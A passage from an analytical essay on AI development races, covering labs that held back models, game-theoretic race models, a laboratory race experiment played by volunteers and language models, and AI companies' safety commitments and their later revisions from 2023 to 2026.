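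Google also had a commercial reason to hold back. Advertising brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in 2021, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less reason to click on an advert. Once a rival was offering such answers, holding back no longer protected that revenue. Theories of patent races describe similar reluctance among established firms. This could explain when Google moved, but explaining why it accepted a lower score on fairness also requires a trade-off between safety and speed. The model allows for harm that falls mainly on whoever deploys, as harm from a faulty chatbot might, and Stafford and colleagues find that followers gamble in that case too.

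The positions later reversed when Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in December 2025 over Google's Gemini 3, as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. So Google's culture alone does not explain such alarm. A memo urging staff to hurry does not show whether OpenAI also lowered any safety standard that month.

### Four models that waited

Google's haste is evidence about how followers in a race behave. The evidence about leaders comes from four models that developers withheld, fully or partly, when they were ahead or arguably ahead.

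| Model | Developer's position | Stated reason | How long it held | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI was ahead of published rivals | Misuse for fake news, spam and impersonation | Nine months, in stages | Two graduate students released a copy after six months |
| Claude, spring 2022 | Anthropic was ahead of public models, but perhaps not of OpenAI's unreleased ones | Safety research, and reluctance to start a race | Until early 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
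| GPT-4, 2022 | OpenAI was ahead | Safety testing | About six months | Google rushed to launch Bard |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic was ahead | Danger of cyberattacks | Still restricted in early May | OpenAI matched it within about a month |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 comes closest to what the formal model predicts for a cautious leader. While OpenAI tested GPT-4, the public was using ChatGPT, which ran on an older and weaker model. In the terms of Stafford and colleagues, OpenAI deployed one level below its knowledge. But this restraint was only partial, because Microsoft's new Bing, which opened to some users in February 2023, was already running on GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI officially released it.

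The GPT-2 decision helps rule out other explanations. OpenAI published a small version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Publishing a model's files takes almost no computing power, so a shortage of chips cannot have caused the delay. OpenAI also had no unfinished product to protect. Critics accused it of seeking publicity, which is harder to rule out because a warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it.

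### Why Anthropic gave up the first move

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company delayed the release by roughly six months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic was unsure how safe the system was and whether it wanted "to kind of kick off a race". He thought the company could have had ChatGPT's success, and that waiting had "real commercial consequences".

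Under a simple winner-take-all model, Anthropic should have released Claude, because it had a system better than anything the public could use and somebody else was likely to move soon. Stafford and colleagues' model allows a leader to wait if pe is small compared with the risk. But a chatbot in 2022 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the risk was small too. Waiting therefore makes sense in the model only if pe was even smaller, either because Anthropic cared little about losing or because it thought a launch had almost no chance of deciding the race.

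The second condition is plausible. If OpenAI's own staff expected little from ChatGPT, Anthropic had no obvious reason to think a chatbot would be worth so much, so the sacrifice may have seemed smaller then than it does now. Launching first also did not decide the race. Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI and overtook it in late 2025 after an update to its coding tool, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. That counts against what the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace told colleagues in 2023, that the first company to introduce a product is the long-term winner.

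The model cannot represent Amodei's second reason, because it assumes that each side's knowledge grows at the same rate whatever anyone releases. A launch therefore cannot start a race or speed one up. To capture Anthropic's reasoning, a model would have to let research accelerate when rivals see what is possible, and Google's response suggests that models should include this effect.

Less flattering explanations could also account for the delay. Anthropic was a young company that may not have had a finished product, or enough computing power to serve millions of people. But in March 2023 it said that it had begun deploying Claude once the best public models came closer to matching Claude's abilities. A company waiting for its product or its chips would have launched when they were ready, whatever others had released. A purely commercial company might still have picked the same moment, because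 ChatGPT had by then shown that there was a market.

Holding models back did little to prevent a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT within the year, and some outsiders have guessed that it hurried because it had heard about Claude. Nobody has established this, but if it is true, even an unreleased model can put pressure on rivals.

### Mythos Preview and the rewards of selective access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because a model so good at finding security flaws could help attackers as easily as defenders. Anthropic was clearly the leader this time, but by 5 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

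Anthropic had not opened the model to the public by then, which counts in favour of its stated reason for holding it back. If it had held back only because a comfortable lead meant it risked little by waiting, it should have reconsidered once the lead was gone. But a few weeks is a short time for such a change to show, and a company short of chips would also limit access to a large model, which is expensive to run.

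Restricting access to a model can also benefit its developer. Large companies and governments want a tool that finds flaws in their software before attackers do, and scarcity gives its owner bargaining power. Anthropic needed bargaining power in the spring of 2026, because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk about two months before the Axios report. By the time of that report, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models. It was also considering a formal role for the government in vetting new models. Anthropic therefore gave up less by restricting Mythos than it would have by refusing to sell it at all, though this doesn't show that it restricted the model for commercial or political gain. A race model that counts every restricted release as a sacrifice will overstate how much the developer gave up.

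### Position or conviction

Amodei was involved in three of the four restrained releases. He helped develop GPT-2 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which later held back both Claude and Mythos Preview. He and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. People with those beliefs might hold models back whether they were ahead or behind, in which case the race would explain very little of their restraint.

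GPT-4 is the exception, because OpenAI tested it at length after Amodei's group had left. OpenAI later cut testing time as its lead shrank, which also suggests that position explains its behaviour better than conviction. Anthropic's years as a follower allow the opposite comparison, because its founders were the same but their position was worse. Amodei says the company kept funding research into the inner workings of its models, though the work had no commercial value for about four years. This is his own account, and funding research is not the same as delaying a release, but one would not expect a desperate follower to do it. Conviction probably explains some of Anthropic's restraint, while position explains more of OpenAI's and Google's behaviour.

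The result about safer technology is the hardest to check. Google defended Bard's launch by pointing to its guardrails, and both Microsoft and Google cited the filters they had built against hateful and harmful content. Better safety technology plausibly made these launches easier to approve. But the result holds only if total risk was higher than it would have been without the filters, and nobody has estimated that.

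Google gambled, as predicted for a capable follower, though it counts as behind only if that means lacking a popular product. Anthropic had a chance to move first in 2022 and did not take it, contrary to the prediction that a lab in that position would. Stafford and colleagues do not make that prediction in general. These events do not test their own account of leaders, because it permits nearly everything the leaders did and depends on enmity and risk estimates that no lab has published.

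## People and language models in a laboratory race

In a laboratory, researchers can set the chance of disaster themselves, as Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Their experiment grew out of a model that Han and three colleagues built in *To regulate or not*. The model predicts how high the risk must be before racing teams settle on safety.

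### Strategies that spread when they pay

Teams in the 2013 model work out their best choice, whereas players in evolutionary game theory copy each other. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with another player's and tends to adopt the other's strategy if that payoff was higher. Strategies with high payoffs therefore spread, even if nobody understands why they work.

In the model of Han and colleagues, a team that always works safely needs W rounds to win a prize. A team that always cuts corners needs only W/s rounds, where s is above 1, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Teams also earn a little in each round, but these earnings hardly matter when the prize is large and close, so the strategies can be compared by prize money per round. If v is the prize divided by W, the payoffs are as follows.

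- Two safe teams get v/2 each.
- An unsafe team facing a safe one gets s(1 − p)v on average, and the safe team gets nothing.
- Two unsafe teams get s(1 − p)v/2 each.

Every team does better when all play safe than when all play unsafe if p > 1 − 1/s. But safe play tends to take over only if it earns more than unsafe play in an evenly mixed population, where a team is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe team gets v/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets s(1 − p)v against a safe rival and s(1 − p)v/2 against an unsafe one. Safe play therefore earns more on average if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

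If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, teams cut corners, and the group is better off that way. Between the thresholds, teams still cut corners, although all of them would do better if none did. Above 78 percent, teams become safe without regulation. With more than two teams, the middle range extends upwards, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. When the prize is far off, earnings in each round matter more, and safe strategies usually dominate.

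### The rules of the experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each got £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and played one race against an anonymous partner. Both players read in the instructions that they represented companies competing for technological supremacy.

In every round, the players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe, then saw each other's move, earnings, progress and risk. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

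The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback and kept what they had earned.

Unsafe play did not end the race sooner, so the thresholds differ from those of the 2020 model. For players who are always safe or always unsafe, joint safety gives a higher payoff once the maximum risk passes 13 percent, and safe play tends to spread once it passes 66 percent. In both versions, unsafe play should take over at a maximum risk of 60 percent but not at 90 percent.

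The rules also make it easy to exploit a rival who always plays safe, since one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that single move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. At the same maximum risk, the loser of a race can do better than the winner. A player who starts safe and then copies a rival who always plays unsafe loses a nine-round race by half a step but keeps 16.6 units, while the winner can expect only 11.8.

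### Higher risk did not make people safer

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but the data supported neither hypothesis.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent at 90 percent risk. The study could have missed a fall of a few points, but a drop as large as the one in an expanded version of the evolutionary model would have been obvious. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs that version and reports that, when players nearly always copy whoever earns more, unsafe play falls from 98.0 percent to 1.9 percent.

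The researchers first measured attitudes to risk by having each person choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe in the race.

After seeing these results, the researchers revised the model and added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, where they expected a clearer difference. Unsafe play was higher there, at 64.0 percent. This is the closest the experiment comes to a successful advance prediction, but it is weak evidence. The three groups played in different months, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the low-risk group but 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. Once the regression accounts for nationality and for the influence that paired players have on each other, the differences between groups are no longer statistically significant.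 It is also easy to predict without a race model that a smaller penalty will lead to more risk-taking.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

The findings about rivalry come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their hypotheses failed. Their main regression covers 2,888 choices by 338 people and estimates how the odds of an unsafe move depended on the previous round.

A player's choice depended most on the rival's last move. If the player had just played safe and the rival unsafe, the player's odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high as if both had played safe (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent. The effect was larger for players who had just played unsafe themselves.

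When both players had been safe in the previous round, being ahead had a coefficient of −0.296 per step, so a player one step behind was more likely to take risks than a level one. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The regression also includes interaction terms that let the effect of position vary with what the players had just done. Adding these terms to the coefficient gives four different effects.

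| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. When the regression assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, the coefficient on position is slightly positive and not distinguishable from zero. The paper's title therefore describes what happened after two safe moves. Those rounds were a minority because players chose Unsafe more often than Safe.

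The reversal may arise because unsafe moves put people ahead. A player who is ahead and has just made an unsafe move has probably made such moves often, and may be a habitual risk-taker. Pham and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a similar reversal among language models. An experiment would have to randomly place some players ahead and others behind to separate the effect of habit from that of position.

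The effect of falling behind also does not show that players were afraid. Only winners risked a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payment for unsafe moves at no risk. In most AI race models, a disaster caused by the winner also harms the loser, which gives a lagging team more reason to be careful.

The evidence for copying is stronger but depends on the statistical method. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls from 0.607 to 0.282, with a p-value of 0.057, in the preregistered type of regression, which lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play. This method may understate copying, because if two players lead each other into unsafe play early on, it counts some of that effect as part of the pair's general level.

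### A model that fits by adding noise

Fernández Domingos and Han explain their results with a model of four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. They included the copying strategy that starts unsafe because many participants had begun that way. The model's strength of selection sets how reliably simulated players copy whoever earns more. At a strength of 2, a player almost always switches to a strategy that earned 50 units more. The model fitted the data best at a strength of 0.01, where the same player switches 62 percent of the time. Players switch between equally successful strategies 50 percent of the time, so earnings have only a weak influence at the best-fitting strength. Simulated players also try a random strategy 5 percent of the time.

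If people picked among the four strategies at random, half of all moves would be unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. The observed rates in the three groups were 64, 56 and 56 percent, so the fitted model has to explain only a modest departure from chance. The researchers calibrated it by choosing settings to match those same groups. A forecast of 58 percent for every group would have been off by at most about six points, while the version of the model with strong selection misses by more than 30 points in each.

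Noisy imitation is compatible with the data, but the fit does not show that it produced the behaviour, because many other very noisy models would also give rates slightly above one half. The model also cannot account for the effect in the paper's title, because none of its four strategies responds to being ahead or behind, although the researchers treat the copying strategies as a rough substitute.

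Evolutionary models describe what happens after many rounds of imitation, whereas each volunteer played a single race and had no chance to learn from other people's results. Selection might be stronger among firms that compete for years, but the volunteers' data cannot support that hypothesis.

Individual choices were also hard to predict. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on the human data, using both players' previous moves, the gap between them, the risk level and the round number. It classified choices as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

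### Language models with the same payoffs

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself. Han and Fernández Domingos were involved in the study, so it was not an independent check. The seven main models were two versions of Anthropic's Claude and five small or fast models from OpenAI and Google. The table gives rates of unsafe play for those five, for people from the second round on, and for the evolutionary model with strong selection.

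| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Google models became safer as the risk rose, as one would expect from the payoffs, but their unsafe play fell far less sharply than in the evolutionary model. The two OpenAI models hardly responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 switched sharply, from almost always playing unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of unsafe play in the first five rounds was 33 percent, which implies that it also played mostly safe at 60 percent risk. Safe play at that risk would be best for the two players together, but the evolutionary model does not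 predict it.

GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54 percent over the first five rounds, close to the human players' 56 percent, but the similarity is superficial. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of people's moves but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. When Pham and colleagues grouped the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, people's races covered all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

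Wording changed the models' play more than the payoffs did. Describing the company's executive as willing to take risks, instead of cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, average unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent regardless of which gamble they had chosen beforehand. The comparison is not quite equivalent, because the models were following a description of someone's attitude to risk, while the people's gambles revealed their own. Even so, researchers can get almost any level of caution from a simulated lab by changing how they describe its executive.

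Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not report this test for the Claude, OpenAI and Google models, which may well have done better.

They also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Safety did not fall steadily as companies were added, but the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so these races are a poor test of the 2013 model's claim about the number of competitors.

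### Spending more than equilibrium predicts

Economists have studied contests in which people spend money to improve their chance of a prize for much longer. In a common version, each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If the prize is V and two players spend x and y, the first player's expected gain is Vx/(x + y) − x. In equilibrium each spends V/4, so two people competing for £10 should spend £2.50 each.

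Most people spend more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed contest experiments and found that median spending was 72 percent above equilibrium. At that rate, two players competing for a £10 prize would each spend £4.30 instead of £2.50, and three players would together spend more than the prize is worth. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, report from 30 experiments that people overspend more when there are more players.

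Sheremeta's possible explanations include mistakes, a distorted sense of probability and pleasure in winning for its own sake. If people enjoy winning, AI executives may race harder than a profit-based model predicts, but if the cause is confusion, experienced executives with advisers may make fewer errors.

The results of the AI race experiment fit random mistakes better than a love of winning. At 10 and 60 percent risk, the equilibrium was to always play unsafe, but people did so less often. At 90 percent risk, they were less careful than in equilibrium. Random mistakes would pull behaviour towards the middle in both cases. They would also cause overspending in contests, since a player who picks a random amount up to the value of the prize spends half that value on average, which is twice the equilibrium amount. Some players may also have avoided the unsafe option because it was labelled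 "UNSAFE".

Contest theory predicts the direction of effects better than their size. Sheremeta (2018) reports that most of its directional predictions hold in laboratory experiments, including the discouragement effect, in which contestants try less hard when they are unequally matched. But these predictions have held less well in races with several stages, which resemble AI development more closely.

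Zizzo (2002), *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a 1987 patent-race model by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers. In that model, a leader invests more than its follower, and the race turns into a monopoly as the gap widens. Neither happened in the laboratory. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support. In a later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players invested the most, leaders less, and followers the least.

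The finding that followers invest least in a patent race is compatible with the finding that people act less safely when behind in the AI experiment. Investment in a patent race costs money that a likely loser will not recover, whereas an unsafe move in the AI experiment paid extra. A lab that falls behind could therefore cut both its research budget and its safety testing. A model that treats both as a single choice of how hard to race could not represent this combination.

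### From volunteers to boards and ministries

The volunteers were 28 years old on average and competed for £2. The model depends on the relative size of payoffs, so the low stakes matter less than the kind of loss. A setback cost a volunteer a bonus and harmed nobody else, so the experiment leaves out the danger to rivals and the public that makes AI races a concern. Unlike the volunteers, boards and ministries decide in groups, answer to regulators or voters, and expect to meet the same rivals again. These conditions could make them more careful, but a minister who fears losing a war might accept risks that the volunteers would not.

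Another difference is that each volunteer learned after every round whether the rival had been safe, while labs see each other's products but mostly have to guess at each other's precautions. So a lab can copy a rival's release date more easily than its testing standards. Google's rush to release a chatbot after ChatGPT resembles the copying in the experiment, but Google was reacting to a launch, not to evidence that OpenAI had cut corners.

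Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but kept the competition fixed, with every volunteer facing a rival, so their experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe paid more in every round, so people might have chosen it often even when playing alone. A comparison group without opponents would have shown the difference and tested the assumption, shared by nearly all race models, that competition increases unsafe play.

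The prediction that play shifts from unsafe to safe between 60 and 90 percent risk was wrong for these volunteers and has not been tested for labs and states. The researchers found the results on copying and falling behind by searching data they already had, so those results are hypotheses for a new experiment to test.

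## Promises to pause: company safety commitments from 2023 to 2026

Players in the laboratory race could only choose safe or unsafe moves. Real AI labs can also make promises, and have made many since 2023, including some to stop development if their models became too dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced promise does not change the outcome, because a lab that has promised to be careful still does better by rushing.

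### What makes a promise between rivals hold

In the earlier example, two labs each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and its careful rival gets 0. Rushing gains a lab 1 whatever its rival does, so a penalty for breaking a promise to be careful deters rushing only if it averages more than 1 per breach. If outsiders notice only one breach in four, the penalty must be above 4, which is more than the highest payoff a lab could get.

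A promise can also hold if the labs face the same choice repeatedly and each stays careful only while the other does. A lab that breaks the promise then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It does at least as well by keeping the promise if it expects at least a one-in-three chance of another round after each one. Each lab must also be able to see what the other did.

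In a stag hunt, where being hasty alone is worth only 2, a promise to be careful can work without a penalty for breaking it if the rival believes the promise. But a lab that plans to be hasty also wants to be believed, because it gets 2 against a careful rival and 1 against a hasty one. A lab's promise is therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave a more general account while working at OpenAI. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p should be careful itself if

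pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where a is its payoff from joint care, b from being careful alone, c from being hasty alone and d from joint haste. Cooperation becomes more likely if p, a or b rises, or if c or d falls. Fines for haste lower c and d, and openness about safety work can raise p. A clause that frees a lab from its promise when rivals are careless raises b, because the lab no longer has to stay careful alone.

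Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are closely matched. They also compared two industries that police themselves. The American nuclear power industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions.

### A model of pledges and cheats

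*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the evolutionary model behind the laboratory race. Before a race, each of two teams can offer to work safely in every round, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A team that does not pledge can cut corners without punishment. If a team pledges and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution such as the European Union can punish it by slowing it down. A partner that does this also loses some of its own speed.

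When partners do the punishing, there are five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to pledge | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe if the other team pledges, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |
| Pledger | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent | No | Always safe |

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, open risk-takers take over when the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, the earlier model's lower threshold. Above that, punishers take over first, then independents as the risk rises further. Open risk-takers lose to punishers because punishers are never careful with a team that has not pledged, so that team has no careful rival to exploit.

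These results depend on how much punishment slows each side. In one example, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher overtakes the cheat and wins. In another, both lose 1 unit of speed. The punisher stops while the cheat keeps moving, and some cheats survive in the population.

The model also shows why pledges might be better than punishing all corner-cutting. When punishment is strong and easy to impose but nobody can opt out, teams act safely even where the risk is so low that the group would gain from moving faster. A regulator would have to know the true risk to avoid this, whereas pledges let teams decide for themselves whether to commit.

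No AI lab can slow down a rival that breaks a promise. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts or damage to a cheat's reputation could serve instead, but the promises of 2023 and 2024 were not contracts between labs. The theory therefore implies that labs will drop burdensome promises or make them conditional on what rivals do, and that they will most reliably keep the promises outsiders can check. It would count against the theory if a lab kept a burdensome, unconditional promise while its rivals refused to match it.

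### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their systems to find dangers, to protect the files that hold a trained model (its weights), and to report what their models could and could not do.

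Much of the wording was vague, such as the passage in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July version covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that stayed just behind the leader had no obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. None of the eight commitments specified a danger at which a company would stop, and the White House did not set up a way to monitor them.

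On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. Each level required stricter safeguards, and if Anthropic could not build them in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

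This promise depended little on what rivals did. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic stated in a footnote that it would not judge a model's risk relative to the risk from other companies' models. It could imagine one exception. If, for example, a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, the company might substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

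In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for responsible scaling policies and described the pause as perhaps the most notable feature of its own policy. It hoped other labs would adopt the same standard and create a "race to the top".

According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model that it still rated high risk after adding safeguards, or further develop one that it still rated critical.

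At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made this kind of policy a shared promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The signatories included the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which still had no published framework two years later. Z.ai's failure to meet the deadline was publicly visible, but the commitments gave nobody the power to penalise it.

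### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, the same month its cuts to testing time became public. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

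Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment makes the clause less of a loophole, because rivals and the public would know OpenAI had used it. But OpenAI alone decides whether the clause's other conditions are met.

Anthropic first changed its policy in small steps. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest round three days late and thought that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

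Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes. For instance, it said that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks that ASL-3 was meant to address. These reasons may well be right, but one of the two changes in 2025 relaxed requirements less than two months before they would have applied, and the other did so in the month they took effect.

These revisions softened the promise to pause but did not remove it. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would stop training any model that matched or surpassed one requiring ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Executives could approve interim measures for the model that had triggered the requirement if those measures gave the same level of assurance.

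On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed its promise to pause.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

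An appendix lists what the company still promises in relation to competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
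| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table contains no promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, the case that worries race modellers most. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly fills this gap. The company would "strongly consider pausing development" or deployment in other situations too, but this is a statement of intent, not a commitment.

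Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with competitors. It had expected the thresholds to be clear, but its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge and it still could not show that they were dangerous. It doubted any company could meet the highest security standards alone, citing a RAND report that called the top standard currently impossible. It had also hoped governments would act by the time models became this capable, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

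The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The 2023 policy allowed revisions with the board's approval, so in a narrow sense Anthropic did not break them. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when it is about to become hard to keep.

### How companies scored on the White House pledges

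The most detailed compliance study covers the 2023 pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against the evidence each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

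| Company | Share of indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 percent. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In Han and colleagues' model, partners who have made pledges to each other hold each other to their promises, and a forum might have a similar effect. But wealth would explain the ranking just as well, as with the safety grades of 2026. Inflection, a much smaller company, signed in the first group with all six members but scored only 37 percent.

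Scores varied more between promises than between most companies. The average was 92 percent for labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. It was 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 17 percent for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 percent for weights, but that is higher than the average their own company scores can produce.

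| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the dangers named in the pledge | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Protecting model weights costs money and is hard for outsiders to check, so its low score is what we would expect if companies neglect promises that others can't easily verify.

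We would also expect this if companies protect their weights without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues gave credit only where there was public evidence, and they accept that publishing too much about security could weaken it. Their method therefore cannot distinguish a company that secretly breaks its pledge from one that keeps it without publishing evidence. It also cannot show whether the pledges changed companies' conduct, because they did not score that conduct before July 2023.

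An earlier check by MIT Technology Review relied on the companies' own answers. Six of the first seven signatories replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and public reporting.

### Conditional promises, copied promises and kept promises

The theory would predict the clauses about rivals. Anthropic's promise to match the protection of careful competitors resembles the pledgers' strategy of acting safely if the other team does. Its promise to delay only while it leads also limits what it can lose by being careful alone.

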